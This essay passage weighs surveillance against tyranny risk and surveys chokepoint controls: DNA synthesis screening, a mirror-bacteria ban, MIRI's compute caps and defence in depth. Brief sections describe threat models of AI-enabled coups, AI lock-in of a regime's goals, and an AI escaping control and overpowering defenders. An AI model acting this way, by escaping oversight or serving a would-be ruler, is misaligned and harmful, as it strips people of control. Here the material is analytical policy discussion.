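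Whether Caplan is right depends on how large those dangers are. His 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 per cent per century. Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next century, one in six, is more than thirty times as high. Someone who accepts Ord's figure could agree with everything Caplan says about succession and still want stronger global enforcement. Caplan, however, doubts that any threat in the book other than nuclear war is more dangerous to his readers than flying.

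He also concludes from history that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is a good reason to distrust drastic campaigns. But poverty tends to fall as an economy grows, and there is no similar reason to expect a dangerous technology to become harmless if left alone.

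### How AI could help a regime last

Advanced AI might solve the problem of succession. Clare suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and aims in an AI system that outlasts its founder. AI might also help the regime find dissenters and give it a decisive military or economic advantage over other countries. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years. This claim is only about feasibility. Clare thinks it unlikely that one totalitarian power will come to dominate the world, and the article for 80,000 Hours mentions the resistance such a regime would meet from its own citizens and from other countries. A world government, however, would have no other countries to oppose it.

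AI could also make it easier to seize power in the first place. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer willing people, especially if developers had made those systems loyal to him personally. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so the argument is a forecast, but the mechanism is simple and doesn't require a machine with aims of its own.

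Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would employ perhaps four million officers to review its alarms. They would be a large expense but also a safeguard, because many of them might refuse orders to hunt down the government's critics or might tell journalists about those orders. Better software would make the system cheaper and reduce the number of innocent people it flagged, but it would also remove most of the officers who could refuse.

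### Comparing the two risks

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let c be the risk of catastrophe over the coming century, and let e be the share of that risk that a prevention system removes. Suppose that the system also adds t to the probability of a lasting world tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be λ times as bad as the catastrophe. If one catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is c without the system and (1 − e)c + λt with it. The system is therefore worth having only if:

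ec > λt

For example, if c is 2 per cent and e is 90 per cent, the system removes 1.8 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If a tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, λ is 0.5. The system is then worth having if it adds less than 1.8/0.5, or 3.6, percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the example only illustrates how the answer depends on them.

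The table gives the largest acceptable value of t, in percentage points, for a system that removes 90 per cent of the risk.

| Risk of catastrophe (c) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 2% | 18 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 4.5 |

The limit rises in proportion to c. If c is 10 per cent, people could accept an 18-point increase in the risk of tyranny. If c is 0.1 per cent, even a 0.2-point increase would be too much. Two people who agree about how dangerous surveillance is can therefore disagree about whether to build it, because they estimate c differently.

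The right value of λ depends partly on which catastrophe the system is meant to prevent. A tyranny might be half as bad as extinction, because people would still be alive and the regime might fall one day. It could easily be worse than civilisational devastation, since a society that lost 15 per cent of its people might recover within a few generations. Bostrom's argument concerns devastation, so λ could well be above 1 in his case. But devastation is more likely than extinction, which makes c larger.

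It is also hard to say how brutal a stable tyranny would be. According to the abstract of *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to keep power might therefore kill far fewer people, particularly if surveillance let it stop opponents early. But rulers with no enemies left might feel free to be more ambitious.

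The same formula also applies to the last few percentage points of prevention. In the illustration, improving the system from 90 to 99 per cent removes another 0.18 points of catastrophe risk, which is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.36 points to the risk of tyranny. If the improvement means putting cameras in every home instead of every laboratory, it could easily fail this test even though the system as a whole passes. If half of the 2 per cent comes from wars that the system would not prevent, e cannot be more than 50 per cent, and the limit on the risk of tyranny added by the whole system is at most 2 points.

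The formula leaves out harms less severe than tyranny. Bostrom expects that people who think they are always on the record might become guarded and conventional, and that those with unusual opinions or ways of life would lose the protection of anonymity. These harms are much more likely than a world dictatorship. He also expects benefits besides preventing catastrophe, such as less crime, milder punishments and fewer wars. A full comparison would add these harms and benefits to the formula, and if c is very small they might matter more than either catastrophe or tyranny.

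### Leaving the cameras off

Keeping such a system on standby until an emergency would not remove the danger of tyranny. Bostrom himself quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez (2013), who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. The officials obey the law scrupulously for many years. But Sanchez argues that the system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and could eventually be controlled by people who would misuse it out of panic, malice or overconfidence.

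His point is that the cameras would outlast the legal limits on their use. A new government can abolish the warrant requirement in a day, but its opponents can't remove the cameras from every home that quickly. Bostrom replies that the risk may be worth taking, which is true if the system satisfies the formula. That condition is hard to meet for a system meant to last, because the risk of abuse accumulates. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody turns the system permanently against the population, the risk over a century is 9.5 per cent. To keep that risk below the 3.6 points in the illustration, the yearly chance would have to be below about one in 2,700, so the safeguards against abuse would need to be almost as reliable as the system itself.

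Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency", which would require the consent of several independent bodies and show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks clever institutional design, machine learning and cryptography might make a system very effective at its official task and still fairly hard to misuse. He leaves open how likely this is in practice.

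Suppose three bodies must all consent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to an abusive request. If they judge independently, all three would agree to only one such request in a thousand. But after an attack they would all be reacting to the same event. If fear made each body 70 per cent likely to agree, all three would agree about a third of the time. Vetoes can also block legitimate requests. If each body approves 95 per cent of these, all three approve only 86 per cent, which lowers e in the illustration from 90 to 77 per cent. The arrangement would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of tyranny by more than about half a percentage point. A reduction of that size seems quite achievable, so structured transparency is probably worth having in any system of this kind, even though it would work worst in a panic.

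Bostrom's most interesting reply is that a careful project started in a calm period might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project from being started in a panic. In the formula, t would then be negative, so the system would be worth having however small c was.

Suppose that, without preparation, there is a 30 per cent chance of a scare that makes governments rush to build universal surveillance. Suppose also that such a crash programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending in lasting tyranny. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 3 per cent. If a system built carefully in advance carries a 2 per cent risk of tyranny and makes the crash programme unnecessary, it lowers the risk from 3 to 2 per cent. But if the chance of a scare is only 10 per cent, the same system raises the risk from 1 to 2 per cent.

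This also assumes that a frightened government would keep the safeguards. If half of all scares led the government to strip them out, and the chance of tyranny were then the same 10 per cent, the careful system would carry a total risk of 3.5 per cent. That is worse than having built nothing, because most of what a frightened government needs would already be in place. Bostrom claims only that the careful project might lower the risk. The best evidence on whether it would is how governments have used their powers in past emergencies.

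### Powers that outlast emergencies

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that governments take emergency powers to protect existing institutions temporarily, but often use them to change those institutions permanently. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". They trace much of the modern American surveillance network to the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and they believe that routine use of emergency powers helped bring down the Roman Republic and the Weimar Republic. In Germany, a decree of February 1933 suspended civil liberties after a fire at the parliament building and stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

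Nuclear weapons come closest to the kind of threat Bostrom describes. According to Cremer and Kemp, the danger of sudden war led the United States to create unprecedented secrecy around its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. This is a problem for structured transparency, because shorter warning times strengthen the argument for letting one person decide.

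These are all powers that lasted, so they don't show how often emergency powers last. Others have ended. Britain gave up the indefinite detention of foreign suspects after its highest court ruled against it, Congress stopped the bulk collection of telephone records about fourteen years after it began, and Section 702 has lapsed, at least for now. This is a better record than Cremer and Kemp suggest. But in each case somebody outside the agency, such as a judge or a legislator, could refuse and survive politically. That is a reason for optimism about surveillance in a democracy with independent courts, but much less reason for optimism about a global authority that no court or voter could remove.

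Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. They take this as evidence that such powers can make a crisis worse. It could also mean that badly prepared governments both lose more lives and rely more on emergency powers. Either way, the finding doesn't support the assumption that governments with more power in an emergency save more lives.

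### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen asks whether engineers could avoid the problem by designing surveillance that makes people freer. He finds Bostrom's version extreme and suspects there are other ways out, but thinks it shouldn't be dismissed reflexively. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

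He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about an average citizen, yet companies like Apple rarely seem to abuse what they know. He points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. So designers have hardly explored what a system that put the public first would look like. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what can happen when the people in charge try to put users first.

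The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple has no police force, its customers can buy a different phone, and it has to obey the courts. A compulsory government system would have none of these limits unless somebody added them, and adding them would be harder under a world government. Nielsen thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and sees this as an advantage for controlling dangerous AI, but Caplan worries about that monopoly.

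Cryptographers might be able to show that a camera reveals nothing until three separate keys unlock it, but they cannot prove that the three keyholders will stay independent or that a future government won't order everyone to wear a different camera. Nielsen acknowledges that nearly all of the design work remains to be done, so his proposal is a reason to fund research but not yet to trust a surveillance system.

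### Who decides how bad a tyranny would be?

Cremer and Kemp argue more broadly that people who study existential risk can make it worse. Climate scientists assess "response risk", the harm that a response to a danger might cause. Cremer and Kemp think that researchers on existential risk rarely do so, even though fear of extinction could justify almost any emergency measure. They cite Bostrom's surveillance proposal and his earlier argument that countries might sometimes have to attack another country pre-emptively to stop it from developing a technology that could cause extinction. They add that the organisations most likely to create such technologies, including armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies, often control surveillance too.

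They describe Bostrom's paper as arguing for the need for extreme surveillance, which is not quite fair, since he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But they worry mostly about what other people might do with his ideas. They note that the paper begins with a box of policy implications, and that the version for general readers ends by addressing people in a position to influence policing and global governance. They compare the risk to Stalin's use of Marx, who never intended to justify a brutal dictatorship. A government looking for an excuse could quote the box and leave out the caveats. It is hard to say how much weight this worry deserves, because aspiring dictators have seldom needed philosophers to justify their actions.

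Cremer and Kemp also object to a small group of people deciding what counts as a catastrophe. On Bostrom's early definition, existential catastrophes include any failure to reach technological maturity. A peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as one, which most people would probably find strange. They trace this definition to utilitarian and transhumanist beliefs that few people share. *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper's reception, describes losing friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders might withdraw their support. That is one side's account, but critics in a field that depends on a few donors may have to seek funding from the people they criticise.

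The objection about definitions mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because he sets its threshold in deaths and lost output, and people can object to 1.2 billion deaths without being transhumanists. Shulman and Thornley likewise defend spending on prevention by counting only what it is worth to people alive today. The objection applies much better to λ, because expertise in biology or computing can't settle disagreements about its value. Someone who mainly wants humanity to spread through space might regard a harsh but technologically ambitious regime as a modest loss and set λ at 0.1, while someone who values freedom above almost everything might set it at 2. At a catastrophe risk of 2 per cent, the first person would accept up to 18 percentage points of additional tyranny risk and the second less than one.

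Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies to decide such questions. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than more uniform groups of individually more capable people, and they expect voters to reject policies that might kill many of them. But elected politicians passed the Patriot Act, and only one senator voted against it. Bostrom expects the public to support mass detention once a few cities have been destroyed. Democratic control probably restrains governments best before an emergency, when people are calm enough to notice what they might lose.

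The need for secrecy is another obstacle, because a public debate about a new weapon might teach people how to make it. But citizens can decide without those technical details how long emergency powers may last, who can end them, and how much additional risk of tyranny they would accept for protection against a given risk of catastrophe.

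## Can tight control of a few materials or machines replace surveillance of people?

A chokepoint is a material, machine or service that a dangerous activity needs and that few suppliers provide. If a good one exists, a government may be able to control it almost completely and leave nearly everyone alone. Such a control can also be hard to abuse. For example, a would-be dictator could do very little with a system that only checks orders for synthetic DNA.

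Bostrom takes most of his examples from biology. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. They could also run background checks on the staff of some laboratories and license amateur biologists. He would also discourage some lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. An enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb in secret, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

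He warns that such measures would do nothing against something like "easy nukes" and may gain only a few years where they do work.

### Vetting laboratory staff

Suppose that 10,000 people in the world have the equipment and training to use a dangerous new technique. A background check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them turns away 100 innocent people. At the same error rate, checking everyone in the world would wrongly flag 82 million. The narrower check therefore harms far fewer people, even though it is no more accurate. It also harms each of them less, since a biologist who fails it loses a job rather than her freedom.

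The United States began requiring FBI checks for people who handle listed pathogens soon after the anthrax letters of 2001. These checks find criminal records well but often miss intentions, especially those formed after hiring. The army researcher whom investigators blamed for the letters had worked in his laboratory for about two decades.

A government can also reduce the number of laboratories that need vetting. Jones Day (2026) describes a July 2026 U.S. policy that limits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The policy's drafters concede that stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would require an act of Congress.

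### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, companies that screen orders compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which biologists, AI developers and former White House officials signed in June, asks American lawmakers to make screening compulsory. It also asks companies to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer. The signatories argue that people who know their orders can be traced will be less inclined to misuse DNA. Tracing won't deter the apocalyptic residual, but it may let the police reach a buyer before he turns his purchase into a weapon.

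Many of the largest gene synthesis companies already screen voluntarily. In 2009 they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members all follow the same screening protocol. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80 per cent. That is an older estimate, and a few large companies could make up most of that share, leaving many small ones outside the consortium.

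Screening is close to a weakest-link problem, so one small company can matter a great deal. If an attacker knows of a single company that will fill his order, careful screening by the others won't stop him.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes that by 2030 over 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all companies would stop a dangerous order, far below the roughly 99.99 per cent that a single-release pathogen might demand. But IFP also wants to keep attackers from finding out which companies would let an order through. If every refusal is reported to the police, a buyer choosing blindly is about two and a half times as likely to be reported as to succeed. Those odds depend heavily on secrecy, which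 could fail all at once if somebody published a list of the companies that don't stop dangerous orders.

The targets also depend on China, which according to ChinaTalk has about 34 per cent of the world's providers. If every company elsewhere screened, coverage would reach only 66 per cent, so meeting the targets would require at least two-fifths of Chinese companies to screen as well. ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks, because neither has a strong reason to oppose it and each can check fairly easily whether the other is doing it. Screening would be a much smaller request than a surveillance treaty.

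### The rules in late 2026

When the US government first issued guidance on screening nucleic acid synthesis in 2010, compliance was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a 2023 executive order made it a condition of federal research funding. The White House published the detailed framework in April 2024, but according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it.

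The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its rules. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job without authorisation from an approved screener, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect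 in October 2027.

These penalties are strong, but they apply to people who depend on federal grants, and a lone attacker probably doesn't. The policy will hinder him mainly if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems. NTI thinks some may do this, but companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* supports the federal approach and notes that California is considering a similar bill, which companies in other states could ignore.

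The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act. They would apply to sales throughout the EU, regardless of who funds the research, but only once the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. That seems right for large exporters, but American rules would do little about a company that sells only in its home market.

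Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the American policy on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who said it would make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals.

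Sentinel Bio, a foundation that has made funding screening a priority, is optimistic about improving it. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that advances in AI and biology could one day make screening less robust than the foundation had hoped, and that the foundation would then move on to other things. It has already started a programme on further chokepoints, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

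DNA screening therefore isn't near-total control yet, and may never be. But it places no burden on people who don't buy DNA and very little on most people who do, so by the cost-benefit standard it would be worth having even if it stopped only a modest share of attempts.

### Agreeing not to make mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria may be the easiest thing to prohibit completely, because nobody has made them and almost nobody wants to. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

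Biologists once saw building mirror bacteria as an interesting long-term project. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such cells themselves, argued that it should not go ahead. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not real. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

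The argument rests on inference from ordinary biology, since testing it directly would mean making the organism. Mirror bacteria might starve outside the laboratory, but that possibility hardly weakens the case for the ban, which gives up only a research goal that a handful of laboratories had considered. Even a one in 10,000 chance of civilisational devastation would mean 120,000 expected deaths.

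The proposal gained support quickly. Scientists and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss it, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. I think three features made this easier than most arms control. First, no company or army depended on mirror bacteria, and anyone who used them as a weapon could not expect to survive. Second, making them would take skilled teams years, and other scientists would probably notice the work. Third, the people most likely to make them were researchers acting in good faith, as in Bostrom's Type 0, who can be persuaded by an argument.

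People still disagree about where the ban should begin. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them cheaply would also be steps towards a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism could let the last step become easy enough for a small group, while starting the ban much earlier would burden many more people and give up medical benefits.

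### Registering and capping computing power

Supporters of a halt to advanced AI propose a far more expensive prohibition, on something that rich companies are trying hard to build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, fears superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at every strategically important activity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development when they choose to. Later they would use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers could justify resuming. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who don't share MIRI's fears should want the switch, since it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

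Barnett and Scher's paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions rather than a finished treaty. Later in 2025 they and two colleagues published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that did the following:

1. **Register the chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that many companies have used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen of them cost about half a million dollars. Members would also track new chips from the factory.
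2. **Cap the training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, around a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller ones would be free.
3. **Restrict the research.** Members would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training methods.

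Someone with the largest legal unregistered cluster, sixteen H100s, could not quickly break the cap of 10²⁴ operations, because reaching it would take about five years at a realistic speed.

Advanced chips are easier to control than most materials or machines. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best AI chips. Large data centres use as much electricity as a town, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would have to watch thousands of buildings, rather than the billions of people the Panopticon would monitor.

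### Does one unsafe system suffice?

The demand for worldwide coverage depends on the premise that a single unsafe superintelligence, built anywhere, is enough for catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state this premise in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and Scher likewise argue that if someone builds such a system soon, humans will by default lose control of it, and that extinction would then be likely. On this view, superintelligence resembles the single-release pathogen, except that whoever releases it may mean no harm.

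In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people will be able to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They also argue that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate power in a few hands and leave everyone else less prepared if the controls failed. Others accept that one system could be very dangerous, but expect defenders with equally powerful systems to contain it. Barnett and Scher doubt this, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

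The answer depends on whether the first AI system to escape control could overcome everyone else before they responded. If it could, one country's refusal to join the treaty can make the whole treaty fail. Otherwise, harm from AI would come in many separate incidents, and slowing down most developers would prevent much of it. No experiment has settled this question. Settling it would require building such a system, which MIRI wants to forbid.

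Barnett and Scher support a halt, but they rate its risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium, no better than their rating for today's light regulation. They rate its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

As researchers find better methods, developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. If a run needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

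C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If g is 3, the requirement after five years is 1/243 of the original. An unchanged legal limit would then permit models that would originally have needed up to 243 times the limit. To keep the same level of safety, the limit has to fall each year, and inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

The usual estimate is that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance falls by a factor of close to three each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

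The table supposes, purely for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train today, a thousand times MIRI's cap.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing power needed after five years | Years until the dangerous run fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1/8 | 17 |
| 1.8 times | 1/19 | 12 |
| 3 times | 1/243 | 6.3 |
| 5.3 times | 1/4,200 | 4.1 |

If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the dangerous run will still need about four times the cap after five years, but will fit under it some fifteen months later. After ten years it will need only 1.7 × 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s could do in a month. For the run to take an unregistered cluster five years again, governments would have to lower the limit from sixteen chips to about a quarter of one. That is roughly the power of the best gaming computers today, so inspections that began with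 data centres would extend to people's homes.

The decay may be slower for small machines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retested important improvements from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. Earlier work had put the total gain over that period at about 22,000 times, but they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, or a factor of at most about 1.5 a year. Much of the rest appeared only in large models. This is encouraging for a cap, since it leaves small machines alone. But these estimates mostly leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length, which has been a major source of recent progress.

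MIRI's ban on efficiency research is meant to slow the decay. Barnett and Scher say that making superintelligence safe could take decades. For a thousandfold margin to last thirty years, efficiency could improve by no more than 26 per cent a year, about a fifth of the present pace on a logarithmic scale. Capping large experiments would help, since researchers need them to test new methods. But people can think of a better method without any special material and send the idea to a friend. To enforce the research ban, the draft treaty relies on legal prohibitions, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which are ways of watching people. They would have to cover perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, far fewer than the Panopticon, which would watch everyone. Still, the longer the halt lasts, the more it depends on controlling knowledge rather than chips.

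A cap on future training does not affect models that developers have already published, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) are on thousands of hard drives. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Earlier that year it had found that a model small enough to run on a single gaming chip could match the best models from a year or less before.

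### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that controls weaken. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that keeping a capability scarce permanently would require increasingly intrusive enforcement. But there is always a gap, which she calls an adaptation buffer, between when the leading developers first reach a capability and when it becomes widely available. She wants governments to use that time to prepare for a world in which everyone has the capability. If AI is about to make it easier to design pathogens, for example, they should use the buffer to get DNA screening working.

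The length of the buffer depends less on the cost of computing than on whether the few companies near the frontier publish their weights. If a model costs $100 million to train and efficiency triples every year, an equally good one costs $1 million after a little over four years. That might be long enough to pass a law and build defenses. But a rival with $100 million can publish an open model much sooner, and Epoch's estimate suggests a typical gap of three months, which is too short for a government to do much. Delaying the release of one dangerous capability is a much narrower control than halting all frontier training, and it may provide most of the useful time.

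Toner's argument is about misuse and doesn't apply to MIRI's main fear. If the first unsafe superintelligence would kill everybody, there would be no time to adapt afterwards. But a halt that weakens over six or ten years still provides a buffer before the dangerous system exists, and Barnett and Scher want to use that time for safety research. Whether the halt is worth its enormous burdens then depends on how much researchers could learn while it lasts. If they need thirty years and get eight, the halt would postpone the catastrophe without preventing it, though eight more years of life for eight billion people would still be a substantial benefit.

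### What companies agreed to in 2026

The steps AI companies accepted in 2026 are much milder. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

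On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

These commitments burden hardly anyone outside the companies, and they create no apparatus that a tyrant would want. They also set no limit on computing power, so a company can honour them all and still train as large a model as it likes. Barnett and Scher would probably class them as a form of the light regulation they consider extremely unsafe. The commitments look more useful to people who reject the single-system premise, because an evaluator inside a company can notice a dangerous capability while it is still new, which is when Toner's buffer begins.

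Evaluators may also see how quickly the company's methods are becoming more efficient, which chip inspectors can't see. A government would need that number to keep a cap at the right level. But an evaluator at OpenAI can't see a large training run by somebody who never signed an agreement. To find that, governments would need at least a register of large clusters, and they could adopt that part of MIRI's draft without the rest.

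## Can several imperfect defences together be enough?

An evaluator inside an AI company and a register of computing clusters would each miss some dangerous training runs. They would tend to miss different ones, so a government with both would miss fewer than with either alone. This approach, called layered defence or defence in depth, combines several imperfect barriers so that a catastrophe occurs only if all of them fail. It is an attractive alternative to near-total prevention because no single barrier has to be nearly perfect or cover everyone.

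### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops the initial disaster from happening. Response keeps a disaster that has begun from becoming global. Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild afterwards. To cause extinction, a terrorist's virus would have to get past the police, outrun quarantines and vaccines, and then reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. The probability of extinction, p, is therefore:

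p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the disaster happens, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

If prevention, response and resilience each fail 10 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. To do as well alone, prevention could fail only once in a thousand times. Resilience comes too late to stop civilisational devastation, so the chance of that is 1 per cent, which is how often prevention and response both fail.

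A good medical response can greatly reduce the share of attempts that the police must stop. In Sotos's more pessimistic case, they had to stop 99.4 per cent to keep the century's risk down to 10 per cent. If doctors can contain nine outbreaks in ten, stopping 94 per cent is enough. If they can contain ninety-nine in a hundred, the police need to stop only 41 per cent, which ordinary policing might achieve.

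Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one people can halve the most times with the money available. A probability close to 100 per cent is hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. If every layer has a decent chance of working and the budget is fairly large, they would fund all three, because the cheap improvements to any one of them soon run out.

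Resilience is the hardest layer to assess. *No Place to Hide*, a review of which regions would best withstand various catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but even Australia would need continued trade. Some qualities that improve resilience also conflict with one another. *Extinction of the human species* gives a more optimistic view of survival. It concludes that it is unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly kill everyone, and argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better prepared for worse ones.

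### When the layers fail together

The figure of 0.1 per cent depends on the layers failing for unrelated reasons. But a single event could disable all three at once. A major war, for example, could divert the police, close laboratories and interrupt food supplies. The table shows how often all three layers would fail if such an event had a 2 per cent chance of happening, and how much various improvements would help.

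| Situation | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.10% |
| Shared cause added (2%) | 2.10% |
| Shared cause, one layer's own failure rate cut from 10% to 1% | 2.01% |
| Shared cause cut from 2% to 1% | 1.10% |
| Shared cause (2%), but one layer protected from it | 0.30% |

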